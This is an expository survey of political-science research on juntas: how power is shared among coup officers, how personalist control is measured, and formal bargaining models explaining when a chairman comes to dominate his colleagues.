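# Power-sharing and personalization inside ruling juntas

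## What a junta is and how one officer can come to dominate it

A junta is a group of officers, usually small, that jointly holds supreme power after a coup. The commanders of the army, navy and air force often sit on it, with one of them as chairman or president. Juntas ruled much of Latin America and Africa in the decades after the Second World War, as well as a few countries in Asia and southern Europe. They have become less common since, but Ben Hammou's *Why we must understand civilian participation in military rule* lists four governments that soldiers overthrew in 2021: those of Sudan, Mali, Guinea and Myanmar.

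The officers who carry out a coup together start as near equals. Each has taken the same risk and expects to share in the rewards. Quite often, a few years later, one of them rules the others and decides promotions, arrests, and whether the group meets at all. Political scientists call this personalization, meaning that a leader gains power at the expense of the group that put him in office. It needs explaining because the other officers command troops and have already shown that they can remove a government.

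### Collegial rule and strongman rule

The phrase "military rule" covers two arrangements that may have little in common beyond being led by a military officer. *Military Rule*, a review of the research by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), distinguishes them by whether other officers can limit the leader. In a military regime, also called collegial rule, a group of high-ranking officers can still block the leader or remove him. A leader whom nobody in the officer corps can limit is a military strongman.

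Job titles are a poor guide to whether officers share power or one of them dominates. Under Idi Amin, who took power in Uganda in 1971, other officers held some of the key posts, but they had little say in basic political decisions, and Amin had many of them murdered. In Brazil, which the military governed from 1964 to 1985, generals consulted one another throughout, most visibly when they negotiated over the next president every few years. Geddes and colleagues consider the officer corps' ability to enforce term limits and manage the succession the strongest sign of collegial rule.

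The amount of military rule counted depends on the definition. One widely used dataset counts a dictatorship as military if its leader wears or has ever worn a uniform, except for service in the Second World War, and includes 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008. The narrower dataset that Geddes and her co-authors built counts only regimes in which several senior officers influenced decisions, and includes 575. The difference between the two totals does not measure strongman rule alone, since a former officer may also govern through a ruling party whose leaders can restrain him. Still, the definitions differ enough that a claim about "military dictators" can be true under only one of them.

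A single label for a whole regime also hides changes in how its leaders share power. Ben Hammou classes Amin and Chile's Augusto Pinochet as personal rulers, and Brazil's generals and the Derg, the committee of soldiers that took over Ethiopia in 1974, as collegial ones. This is a fair first sorting, but leaders generally become strongmen after the seizure of power. In their first months, most military governments are improvised and somewhat chaotic. Leadership tends to be collegial, and the junta's membership may change quickly. One leader's personal control can later grow, and it can also shrink again. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, therefore measure personal control each year, using a score built from eight indicators.

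Neither arrangement requires soldiers to run everything. Turkey's generals, who ruled collegially from 1980 to 1983, left the economy to civilian technocrats and worked with civilian allies who had wanted the army to step in. Collegial rule depends on who can stop the leader, and civilians seldom can when the officers appoint them and can dismiss them.

### Who seizes power, and who keeps the leader there

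The people who make a coup are not quite the same as those who later sustain the government, and this difference explains much of how personalization happens. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz use the term "seizure group" for the small group that ousts the old government and that group's organized supporters. After a coup, the seizure group consists of the plotters and the part of the army, possibly all of it, that backed them less actively. The first inner circle comes from this group. The ruling coalition is the people whose support keeps the leader in office and who could jointly remove him.

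On the day of the coup, the group that seizes power and the group that could later remove the leader largely overlap. A coup needs many officers to at least stand aside, so the seizure group is often large. But some of those officers have no means of removing the leader afterwards, so he can drop them without much danger. He can then keep their share of money and posts, or give it to someone whose support he needs more.

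Juntas also form in quite different ways. In Turkey in 1980, General Kenan Evren and the rest of the high command planned the takeover, and the generals voted on it at the War Academy. They then governed through the National Security Council, which included the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie. This was an institutional coup, in which the army acted as a body and its chain of command stayed intact. Juntas of this kind usually choose their highest-ranked officer as leader because the other members are already used to obeying him.

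A factional coup is carried out by part of the officer corps, often majors and colonels, acting without the generals or against them. These plotters must break the chain of command to seize power, but they need the army to respect it afterward. Some deal with this by recruiting a more senior officer to lead. After the 1975 coup in Bangladesh, junior officers and former officers released General Zia from jail and made him Chief Martial Law Administrator because they feared the army would not accept someone of their own rank. In Benin in 1972, even more junior plotters invited Major Mathieu Kérékou to lead. Both groups wanted a figurehead, but neither got one. Zia quickly shut out his sponsors, arrested those who then tried to oust him and executed their leaders. Kérékou had excluded the original plotters from government within three years, and apparently had one of them killed.

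*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) classifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. High-ranking officers led the most coups, middle- and lower-ranking officers led a substantial share, and civilians led a small number.

A general's rank is only a rough sign of whether his subordinates will honor the commitments he makes, which is harder to observe. In a disciplined army they will, so his promise to support the leader and his threat to withdraw that support are both credible. *Military Rule* contrasts such armies with those split by ethnic or personal rivalries, where a junta member cannot guarantee what the officers below him will do. Leaders of divided armies sometimes try to spread the benefits more widely by ruling through a large military committee instead of a small junta. Others look for support outside the army. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed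 Rivals* (2009) reports that dictators from less professional armies were more likely to found a party.

### Coups that replace the leader and coups that end the regime

A coup may remove one man or a whole ruling group. *How Dictatorships Work* defines a regime as the basic rules, written or not, by which a country chooses its leaders and policies, including the unspoken rule about which group a leader must come from. If one general on the military council pushes out another and the council goes on as before, it is a reshuffling coup, which changes the leader but not the regime. If the new government is based on different regions, religions or ethnic groups, or throws out the civilians who belonged to the old inner circle, the coup has ended the regime. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) makes a similar distinction, based on whether the plotters want to preserve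 the ruling coalition or alter it significantly.

The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) applies the regime definition to every successful coup against an autocratic government from 1970 to 2006. Of the 78 coups, 40 were reshuffling coups, which removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship. Argentina's junta had two of these, in 1970 and 1971, and the Greek colonels had one in 1973. The other 38 ended the regime, as the overthrow of Haile Selassie did in Ethiopia in 1974. Reshuffling coups were therefore common, but the count does not measure how often juntas remove their chairmen, because it includes reshuffles that did not involve a junta, such as a palace coup in Oman.

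Classifying failed coups is harder, because the coder has to guess what the plotters would have done. Under the appendix's rule, a plot by officers who wanted to restore their own power against the leader counts as an attempted reshuffle unless there is evidence that the plotters would have changed who could rule, for instance by shutting out the leader's family or ethnic group. The rule is sensible, but it has the odd effect that the further a leader has gone in replacing his colleagues with relatives and kinsmen, the more likely an attempt to undo this is to count as an attack on the regime itself.

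Coups are only one way that insiders replace a dictator. Geddes and colleagues found that the regime outlived the dictator in about half of all cases. Coups caused roughly a quarter of the replacements in surviving regimes, and 85 percent of those coups replaced one military dictator with another. Most of the other replacements resulted from deaths, party decisions, or term limits that the inner circle enforced.

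### Why a junta needs a chairman

Junta officers appoint a leader, despite the danger he poses to them, partly for practical reasons. Somebody has to speak for the new government at home and receive ambassadors. The ministries and provinces need consistent orders, and emergencies require decisions before a committee can meet. When the officers disagree, as they soon will, somebody has to mediate and eventually decide.

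Plotters face immediate pressure to settle all this, and many have given it little thought. *How Dictatorships Work* quotes historians who say that the men who took power in Iraq in 1968 had no clear idea of day-to-day administration. In Mauritania in 2008, the officers carried out their coup swiftly but had not properly worked out who would sit on the ruling council. Sometimes more than one plotter assumes he will lead. In this situation, a group falls back on whatever hierarchy it already has.

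The chairman may be weak when he takes office. His colleagues may have picked him for that reason, or made him retire from active duty so that he cannot control their careers. But the post gives him resources that none of them can match. He has the most direct access to the state's revenue from taxes, natural resource exports and foreign aid. He has a large say in appointments, so he can place loyal men in existing offices or create new agencies for them. He also sees the reports of all the internal security services, while a colleague who runs one ministry or one branch of the forces sees much less. His information is still limited, because people around a dictator have good reason to hide what they think of him, but his colleagues have even less.

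The chairman also has the advantage of moving first. He proposes how to divide money and posts, and the others can accept or refuse. An officer who thinks that he and his friends could replace the chairman will compare the offer with what he might get under a new one. But if he thinks that refusing would only get him thrown out, he may keep supporting the chairman for quite a small share, because the alternative is nothing, or prison. This is the core of the argument in *Power Concentration*, and it explains why a chairman's colleagues can steadily lose power without ever breaking with him.

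### A bargain without an enforcer

Officers often see the danger that one of them will come to dominate, and make rules to prevent it. Those from professional armies, who tend to be legalistic, may negotiate detailed arrangements before the coup for fixed terms, rotation of the presidency and consultation on policy. But if the leader breaks these agreements, no court or police force stands above the junta to stop him, as they can stop an elected president who overstays his term. The officers command the only bodies that could enforce a judgment, and the leader may command the most important of them. The political scientist Milan Svolik made this lack of an outside enforcer a starting point of his formal model of dictatorship.

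An agreement among officers therefore lasts only as long as they can punish anyone who breaks it. At first they can, because arms and men are spread among them. Geddes and colleagues point out that any officer with a few hundred troops could oust the leader. The leader therefore cannot be sure that his colleagues will leave him in place even if he keeps his word. He has reason to fear losing office, since within a year of doing so, a fifth of dictators have been jailed or died violently, and another fifth have fled abroad. His colleagues face similar penalties if they plot against him and fail. Each side has a motive to strike early, but the officers also have a motive to tolerate a good deal before they risk acting against him.

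The leader needs to make the other officers' threat of a coup less believable, and he has two blunt ways to do it. He can purge officers or officials by dismissing, arresting, exiling or killing them. He can also use counterbalancing, which means creating armed units with separate chains of command so that no single force can stage a coup. Haiti under the Duvalier family, who were civilians but also feared the army, is an extreme example of counterbalancing. An American embassy assessment of 1977 put the army at about 5,800 men, by far the largest of the regular services. Yet the embassy considered the special departments, which took their orders directly from the president, the most powerful forces in the country, and the Presidential Guard the most influential of them. Officers generally resent such units, and they have good reason to. Once a leader has a guard that the other commanders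 cannot give orders to, the number of troops each of them has matters less than it did when the junta seized power.

Juntas that began with the same problem have had very different outcomes. In some, the leader escapes his colleagues' control and rules them as a strongman. In others, they remove him while they still can, and one of them takes his place. In still others, the presidency passes from one general to the next, and nobody holds it long enough to gain personal control.

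## How personal rule is measured, how common it is and what follows from it

Geddes and colleagues estimated how far rulers in some 200 dictatorships since the Second World War had escaped the control of the people around them. They used signs such as whom the leader promoted, who commanded the secret police and whether the president had raised his own guard. Outsiders can find these out more easily than who won an argument inside a junta, which they seldom learn. The resulting personalism score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more personal control.

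### Eight signs and one number

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divide the score's eight indicators into two groups. For the security forces, coders record whether the leader:

- personally controls the security apparatus;
- promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his own group, or forces other officers to retire;
- has created a paramilitary force, presidential guard or new security service loyal to himself;
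- imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

For the party and high office, they record whether he:

- makes high office depend on personal loyalty;
- has founded a new support party since taking power;
- controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- has a party whose executive committee is missing or merely approves what he decides.

Seven of these are yes-or-no questions. The one on promotions has three grades, from 0 to 2.

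Counting the yes answers would treat every sign as equally telling. Geddes and colleagues instead use an item-response model, a method that psychologists use to score tests. An examiner cannot see a candidate's ability directly and has to infer it from the answers. Some questions are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, and some are so badly written that the answers reveal little about anyone. In the personalism score, personal control takes the place of ability and the eight indicators take the place of the questions. For a yes-or-no indicator, the model has the form

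P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the leader's unseen personal control. The threshold b is the level of control at which a yes becomes as likely as a no. The weight a measures how sharply the indicator separates leaders with more control from leaders with less. The model estimates the weights and thresholds from the answers for all regimes together. It then finds the θ that best fits each leader's answers in each year, and the researchers put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

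By his second year, a hypothetical general has promoted his friends in the army and given the ministries to loyal men, and the other six answers are no. In his third year he takes personal command of the intelligence service and raises a presidential guard. Suppose that promotions, high office and control of the security apparatus each have a weight of 1.5, founding a party has 0.5, and the rest have 1, and that the thresholds are −1 for promotions and high office, −0.5 for the security apparatus, 0 for guards and purges, 0.5 for the two indicators on the party committee and 1.5 for founding a party. If promotions count as a plain yes or no, and leaders follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, his score rises from about 0.31 to about 0.55. If he had jailed rival officers and founded a party instead, it would have risen only to about 0.45, because those two indicators have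 less combined weight.

A score of 0.55 shows where the general stands relative to the other dictators in the data. The scale has no natural unit, so the score does not mean that he holds 55 percent of the power, or that he is nearly twice as powerful as he was at 0.31.

### Where the score can mislead

Several of the indicators require a coder to judge, for example, whether a colonel was promoted for loyalty or merit, or whether a party committee ever refused the leader anything. Historians have written a good deal about some dictators and very little about others, so the evidence is uneven.

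Coders also judge early events knowing what happened later. A general's first round of promotions looks like the start of a takeover if he went on to rule for twenty years, but the same promotions may look routine if he fell after eight months. This could make early appointments seem a better predictor of one-man rule than they would have seemed to officers at the time.

The eight indicators are only loosely correlated. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of failed coups by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and John Chin, reports correlations between them of 0.099 to 0.492. Two leaders can therefore reach similar scores in different ways, and a leader can dominate without doing much that the indicators measure. Lee Kuan Yew, for example, scored 0 throughout the 25 years he governed Singapore after independence. Three of the indicators concern a ruling party,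 so they are of little use for assessing juntas that govern without one.

Purges are the most ambiguous sign of personal rule. A leader may jail rival officers because nobody can stop him or because he thinks they will soon move against him, and the model counts both as evidence of control. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found only seven dictators whose first security measure was a purge alone. All seven purged in their first year, and they lasted 3.7 years on average, against 8.8 for all dictators. Moussa Dadis Camara, who took power in Guinea in December 2008, purged officers, promoted loyalists, created a paramilitary group and took control of the security forces, all within about a year. He was out of power by mid-January 2010. He looked like a strongman on the security indicators, but he may have acted so quickly out of fear.

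The main dataset also stops in 2010, so it has no scores for Egypt under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi or for the officers who have seized power in the Sahel since 2020. Any comparison with them has to rest on evidence from the individual cases.

### How often one officer ends up ruling the others

According to Geddes and colleagues, military strongmen make up roughly half of all military-led autocracies. This is the closest figure to a base rate, but it does not show that half of all juntas fall under one man.

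The estimate seems to count country-years, so a strongman who rules for twenty years counts ten times as much as a junta that returns to barracks after two. It also includes former officers who never sat on a junta. The underlying dataset gives each regime one label for its whole duration, even if the officers lost power to their chairman partway through.

Studies classify mixed regimes differently. The 575 country-years of "military" rule in the narrower dataset include regimes coded as military-personalist hybrids. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025) uses the same categories to study economic growth but counts those hybrids as personalist. Both choices are reasonable, but the hybrids are the most important cases for studying personalization inside juntas, because their leaders have gone some way toward dominating their fellow officers while some collegial rule remains.

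Measures of personal rule agree with one another much less than measures of autocracy do. Blattman and his co-authors converted six measures of personal rule into yes-or-no classifications and found that, among autocracies, the correlations between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. The correlations between eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. The six measures broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, though they date the start and end of his personal rule slightly differently. Later evidence about his junta casts some doubt on that classification. The measures disagree outright about Mao's China.

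Studying leaders instead of regimes helps show when personalization begins. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked at 466 dictators, civilian and military, between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 93, or a fifth, made none of the eight moves toward personal control, although the paper's conclusion gives 18.6 percent. Most of the others made their first move very early. The most common first move on the security side was to promote loyal officers. It was the only first move for 139 leaders, 84 percent of whom made it within a year of taking office. Some of these leaders may have inherited an army that already promoted men for loyalty.

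One such step is weak evidence of personal rule, since a chairman can promote his friends and still lose a vote in the junta. 196 leaders never made another move on the security side after their first. Those who did usually waited some years. Twenty leaders who began by promoting loyalists later carried out a purge, on average five years after the first step, and eleven took personal control of the security apparatus after about six years.

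The scores suggest a similar pace. Leaders who began with only loyalty-based promotions averaged 0.14 over their first three years and 0.34 over their whole time in office. About half of them had come to power in a coup. Across all dictators, the average score climbs quickly in the early years and levels off after about twenty. But the median dictator lasts only five years, so the later averages cover only the leaders who survived, who may have been stronger from the start.

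There is no reliable figure for the share of juntas that end in one-man rule. A proper count would start with every junta whose members shared power at the outset, set in advance the score at which one of them counts as a strongman, and follow every case to the end, including those in which colleagues removed the chairman after six months. None of the counts above does this. They show that one-man rule is a common outcome, but not that it is the usual one.

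### Coups, assassins and the leader's survival

Collegial military leaders have good reason to want more personal control. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* separates collegial from personalist military rule and finds that only the collegial kind has the fragility for which military government is known. Collegial leaders are more likely than other autocrats to lose office, both by regular procedures and by force, and the forced removals tend to be reshuffling coups. This fits the idea that strongmen are safer because their fellow officers can no longer punish them.

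The data on tenure also suggest that personalizing power helps a dictator last, though they overstate the benefit. Apart from two unusually long-lived leaders, the dictators who made no personalizing move lasted 2.7 years on average. Eight leaders who began with both loyal promotions and control of the security apparatus, and purged later, lasted 22.6 years. But their purges came, on average, more than eight years after their first moves. A leader who survived that long had already outlasted most dictators, whatever effect the purge then had. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda say more research is needed on whether personalism prolongs a dictator's rule.

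Personal control may protect a leader less against assassination than against coups. Chin, Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright collected data on attempts to kill dictators. They count any concrete illegal action to kill the ruler as an attempt, but class killings that form part of a coup as coups. The distinction is useful because an assassin needs fewer accomplices than a coup plotter does. A leader who has made it hard for his officers to trust one another has removed the main condition for a coup, but a bodyguard acting alone can still shoot him.

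The two kinds of attack also seem to affect the survivor differently. The score jumps after failed coups. After failed assassinations, it falls sharply and then recovers slowly, according to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which uses a sample of regimes with at least one failed attempt and no successful one. The appendix's explanation is that an assassin exposes few of the leader's rivals, and that surviving an attempt is mostly luck. Other officers therefore have little reason to conclude that the leader has become too strong to oppose.

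### War, repression and the way out

Losing office is more dangerous for strongmen than for collegial leaders, and this may affect how strongmen govern. Studies using the broad definition of military rule find that military dictators are especially likely to face exile, prison or death after their fall, while studies using the narrow definition find this of personalist leaders. Geddes and colleagues reconcile these findings by noting that military strongmen count as military dictators under the broad definition and as personalist leaders under the narrow one.

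Military strongmen may take risks abroad that a committee would refuse. Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that they were more likely to start wars than juntas or civilian personalist rulers, and that both of those were more warlike than party dictatorships and democracies. An earlier study by Brian Lai and Dan Slater had attributed the difference between military and party rule to the weak political base of soldiers in general. It found that whether civilians held formal powers to restrain the ruler made no difference. Weeks looked instead at whether other officers could restrain him. Together, the two results suggest that only fellow officers can hold a military ruler back. The comparison cannot rule out every other explanation, however, because a hostile neighbour can make war more likely under any government and may also affect how much officers stick together.

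The evidence on repression is less consistent. Christian Davenport found that personalist dictatorships restricted civil liberties more than collegial military regimes did. But military regimes were no better than other autocracies on torture, killings and disappearances, which were less common only under party regimes. A junta whose members can outvote their chairman may therefore still use torture.

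The contrast is clearest in how regimes end. Geddes and colleagues compare collegial military regimes with party and personalist dictatorships that collapsed between 1946 and 2010. The personalist group includes both civilians and military strongmen.

| How the regime ended | Collegial military | Dominant party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents forced it out | about 43% | 64% | over 90% |
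| Democracy followed | nearly 62% | under 45% | 36% |
| Incumbents ran in the transitional election | 19% | 83% | 78% |

Officers who value the unity of the army can negotiate a return to barracks and keep their careers, but a strongman does not have that option. Some of the difference may still come from causation running the other way. A junta that hands over power after three years has given its chairman little time to become a strongman, so an early exit may prevent personalization as much as collegial rule produces an early exit. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* also finds that collegial regimes are fragile mainly because they are more likely to democratize, and does not find that they are more likely to give way to another dictatorship.

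Kim (2021), in *Previous Military Rule and Democratic Survival*, argues that a new democracy is at greater risk of another military intervention after collegial military rule than after personalist military rule. Collegial rule leaves behind a more cohesive and hierarchical army, which stays organized and politically powerful under the democracy. A strongman who breaks up his officer corps to protect himself may unintentionally leave his successors an army less able to act together against them.

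### The dispute over growth

In the raw figures, personalist autocracies grow more slowly than other regimes. Blattman and colleagues compare 176 countries from 1961 to 2010 and find that democracies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year, autocracies with working institutions by 2.31 percent and personalist autocracies by 1.37 percent. To test whether this gap holds up, their paper, revised in January 2026, estimates income per person while controlling for fixed differences between countries, shocks that hit all countries in the same year, and each country's income in the previous four years. It includes past income because regimes often change during a slump.

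The answer depends on the measure of personalism:

| Measure of personalism | Income gap between personalist and other autocracies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner, power consolidation | −0.99% | 0.34 |
| Veto players | −0.86% | 0.31 |
| Geddes and colleagues, regime categories | −0.64% | 0.44 |
| Geddes and colleagues, personalism score | +0.12% | 0.34 |

These are differences in the first year after a change of regime. The first two are statistically clear. There is no penalty with the personalism score or with two other measures based on formal limits to executive power. Blattman and his co-authors defend a cautious version of their thesis, that wherever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes account for the difference. The results fit this version, but it does not apply where the data show no general growth penalty for autocracies, as with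 the definition of autocracy that Geddes and colleagues use.

Joan Timoneda concluded in 2024 that many highly personalist regimes grow well. This need not contradict the growth penalty. Blattman and colleagues find that growth rates vary far more among autocracies of both kinds than among democracies, so a group with a lower average can still contain many fast growers. Timoneda's finding is evidence against the view that personal rule dooms an economy, while the penalty, where it appears, concerns the average risk.

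It is harder to explain why two respectable measures of personal rule give different averages. The main reason is more likely to be that they pick up different kinds of power than that they cover different countries, since the estimates change little when Blattman and his co-authors restrict one measure to the countries that another covers. Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner's measure draws on factors such as how many posts the ruler holds and whether his relatives hold office, while the personalism score puts more emphasis on control of armed force. With the Gandhi and Sumner measure, private investment is about 4.5 percent lower in personalist autocracies than in other autocracies, and riots are more common, but inflation and trade show no clear difference. Perhaps investors worry more about a ruler whose relatives hold office than about one who controls the security forces. If so, a chairman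 could free himself from his fellow officers by taking over the security forces without causing economic damage that shows up in these figures.

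## Bargaining between a coup leader and his fellow officers

A chairman who wants the secret police or the presidential guard under his own command has to take them while his fellow officers can still overthrow him. Political scientists have built several formal models, simplified games with stated players, moves and payoffs, to work out when he would succeed. The models differ mainly in how much the other officers can see and whether they act together.

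### Svolik's model

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) describes a game in which a dictator and a ruling coalition govern together without an outside enforcer, and each can resort to force. The assumption about force is realistic. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or settled conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

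The game has many rounds. In each round, the dictator either keeps to the agreed division of power or uses his position to take more. The coalition sees only imperfect signs of which he has done, and it uses them to decide whether to attempt a coup. If it does not attempt one and he was taking more, he starts the next round stronger, and a coup is then less likely to succeed.

The officers in the ruling coalition stage a coup against their leader when doing so, despite the risks, looks better than leaving him in place. Because a coup is risky, he can take some more power without provoking one. He cannot remove the officers' suspicion by promising restraint, because he would have every reason to break the promise once he was safe.

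The game can settle into one of two states, contested or established autocracy. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, which limits what he takes. Coups remain possible, and because the allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing, they may move against a leader who kept to the bargain or overlook one who broke it. If the dictator takes enough without being stopped, the regime becomes an established autocracy. The threat is then no longer credible, because a coup isn't worth the risk to his allies even if they can see clearly what he is doing.

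The model thus explains why one leader ends up as first among equals and another as a strongman without assuming that they differ in character. Both want more power, but the strongman survived the dangerous period. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) begins with a civilian example, Joseph Stalin, who started as a little-known associate of more famous revolutionaries and gradually defeated his rivals in the Soviet leadership.

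### When a coup is worth the risk

A simpler example shows why gradual gains can succeed. It is an illustration and not Svolik's own. Take one officer who can speak for everyone who would join him. A successful coup gains him W = 10, a failed one costs him L = 20, and staying put is worth V = 4. If the chance of success is p, a coup pays when

pW − (1 − p)L > V

which is the same as

p > (V + L) / (W + L)

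With these numbers the right-hand side is 24/30, or 0.80. The officer thinks that his chance is 0.78, so he waits.

Now suppose the chairman takes over one of the officer's regiments. This cuts the value of staying put from 4 to 3, so the chance of success the officer needs to justify a coup falls to 23/30, or about 0.767. If he learns of the plan before the transfer, his chance is still 0.78, and he strikes. But he would have used the regiment in the coup, so losing it lowers his chance to 0.74. If he learns of the transfer only afterwards, he does nothing, though he is angrier than before and has a worse position to defend.

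The size of each step matters as well as its secrecy. Suppose the chairman wants to take three-quarters of what the officer has, which would cut V to 1 and the officer's chance to 0.66. He can do it all at once or in ten equal steps, each lowering V by 0.3 and the chance by 0.012.

| What the officer faces | V | Chance he needs | Chance he has | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grab | 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Waits |
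| Regiment, seen in time | 3 | 0.767 | 0.78 | Strikes |
| Regiment, seen too late | 3 | 0.767 | 0.74 | Waits |
| One large grab, seen in time | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Strikes |
| First of ten small steps, seen in time | 3.7 | 0.79 | 0.78 | Waits |
| Last of ten small steps, seen in time | 1 | 0.70 | 0.672 | Waits |

A fellow officer also waits at each intermediate step. Each step slightly reduces what he has to defend, and reduces his means of defending it by slightly more. The chairman can therefore reach in ten steps a position that would have got him overthrown if he had tried to take it in one. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, describes purging rivals as a similar gamble, because a purge may provoke an immediate coup but leaves fewer people able to mount one later.

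An obvious objection is that the officer in the example is short-sighted. If he knew that nine more steps would follow and leave him with only 1, he would stage a coup at the first step, when it is worth 0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 20 = 3.4. Small steps work on a far-sighted officer only if he cannot tell what they will lead to.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a probability q that a batch of odd promotions starts a campaign that will leave him with 1. Otherwise the promotions are routine and he keeps his 4. Waiting is worth 4 − 3q, so he should strike only if q is above 0.2. Suppose also that such campaigns are under way in one year out of ten, and that odd promotions occur in 80 percent of those years and 30 percent of ordinary ones. When he sees odd promotions, the probability of a campaign is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23 percent, and he strikes. If the chairman disguises his moves better,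 so that odd promotions occur in only 60 percent of campaign years, the probability is about 18 percent, and he waits.

In the first case, the officer is right to strike, given his payoffs, but in 77 percent of such strikes the chairman has done nothing wrong. A chairman who keeps his word therefore also has reason to want the other officers well informed.

### Councils that make cheating visible

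Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, start from this shared interest. In their model, a ruler holds a share λ of the country's power and needs a larger share, κ, to govern. He makes up the difference by recruiting allies, promising each a payment β in proportion to the power that ally brings. He has money to pay them in good times but none in a crisis, when even an honest ruler pays nothing.

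An ally who has received nothing may not know whether the treasury is empty or the ruler has kept the money. The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling in favour of a challenger, which is a crude response when the shortfall may be real. If they never rebel over missing payments, the ruler can claim every year that there is no money, but if they always rebel, they destroy a workable arrangement the first time revenue falls short.

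A rebellion succeeds if more than a proportion ρ* of the allies join. Those who join get θ, the challenger's offer, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. Those who stay loyal get nothing if the ruler falls. If he survives, they get b, which equals β if he has kept his promise and 0 if he has cheated. If everyone knew θ exactly, then over a wide range of offers each ally would rebel if he expected the others to and stay loyal otherwise. Boix and Svolik therefore assume that each ally hears of the offer privately and slightly inaccurately, as plotters would.

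This small change gives a definite answer. An ally who is just on the point of rebelling cannot tell whether the others have heard better or worse news than he has, so for him every level of participation is equally likely. The chance that too few join is then simply ρ*. Loyalty is worth ρ*b to him and rebellion is worth θ − ρ*r, and the two are equal when

θ = ρ*(b + r)

The allies rebel when the challenger offers more than this. For example, let β be 1, r be 2 and the offer be 1.2. If half the allies have to join, a ruler who pays them is safe because they would rebel only for more than 1.5, but a ruler who cheats will fall because they would then rebel for anything more than 1. If 80 percent have to join, these thresholds rise to 2.4 and 1.6, and the ruler is safe whether he pays or not, so it does not matter how much the allies know about his accounts.

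A council, party committee or legislature with regular meetings and known procedures helps in the first case. The allies see more of what the ruler sees, and they can notice a breach of procedure even when they cannot observe the money. Suppose the junta in the officer's example had agreed to discuss every promotion to general. Promotions made without discussion might still occur in 80 percent of campaigns but in only 2 percent of ordinary years. An officer who learned of one could be about 82 percent sure that a grab was under way, and he would rarely act by mistake. Boix and Svolik therefore expect coalitions with such bodies to last longer and to survive economic slumps better.

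They also expect the benefit to vanish once power has shifted far enough towards the ruler, because he then has no need to keep the body going and its members cannot stop him from abandoning it. One of their two historical cases is the Soviet Politburo, a committee through which party leaders could constrain Stalin only while they could still threaten his position. The other is Mexico in the years before its ruling party established a stable regime.

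Boix and Svolik also use data on many countries. They find that two rough indicators of the balance of power, the concentration of exports and the end of the Cold War, affect whether dictatorships have legislatures in the directions the model predicts. They also find that leaders with institutions last longer, but this is weaker support than it looks, because a steady balance of power could keep both the legislature and the leader in place even if the legislature had little effect. A legislature also differs from a junta in that most of its members command no troops and learn of a colonel's transfer only when it becomes public, whereas the commander of the navy can hear of it directly from the colonel.

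Better information does not help officers who receive it too late. If they discover a breach only after it has given the chairman control of the capital's garrison, they will be certain of what he has done but too weak to reverse it (the third row of the table).

### Divided officers

Svolik treats the ruling coalition as one player, whereas *Power Concentration*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, centres on its divisions. A group that was disciplined before the seizure of power can bargain as a unit, and the leader has to meet its demands. If the group consists of factions, he can bargain with each separately, and a faction that asks for too much may lose its share to another.

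The earlier payoffs show how much this can be worth to the leader. Three officers who have a 0.78 chance of succeeding together each value a coup at 3.4, so each must receive at least that much to stay loyal. An officer who has to act alone, with a chance of perhaps 0.3, values a coup at −11 and will accept 1, or nearly anything better than dismissal. The leader can therefore give his officers much less and keep their support, even though he has gained no troops. Even in a united group, each member would prefer that somebody else take the risk of resisting.

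Unity also makes an officer's support more valuable to the leader, because a commander whose subordinates obey him can deliver the support he promises. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* argues that a dictator with a professional army should therefore accept institutions that oblige him to consult his officers. In a factional army, he can pay a colonel in full and still be overthrown by the colonel's captains. Benin had a series of such coups before Kérékou took over in 1972. Its leaders could not protect themselves by sharing more, because they had limited money to share.

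A divided officer corps may produce either a strongman or a rapid succession of short-lived leaders, and the bargaining argument by itself does not settle which. Geddes and colleagues find higher personalism scores where the group was divided before it seized power. It is sensible to use divisions from before the seizure, because a chairman who is gaining control has good reason to create new ones. However, historians usually know much less about an army's quarrels before a coup than after it.

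Officers who distrust one another can still share power for a long time. Gehlbach and colleagues set out a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which members of a group can expel others whenever they have more combined power, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to strength. No member can make a binding promise not to expel his partners later. If the heads of three services have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be left with a stronger partner who could expel him. The weaker officer therefore refuses to join, and all three stay in the junta.

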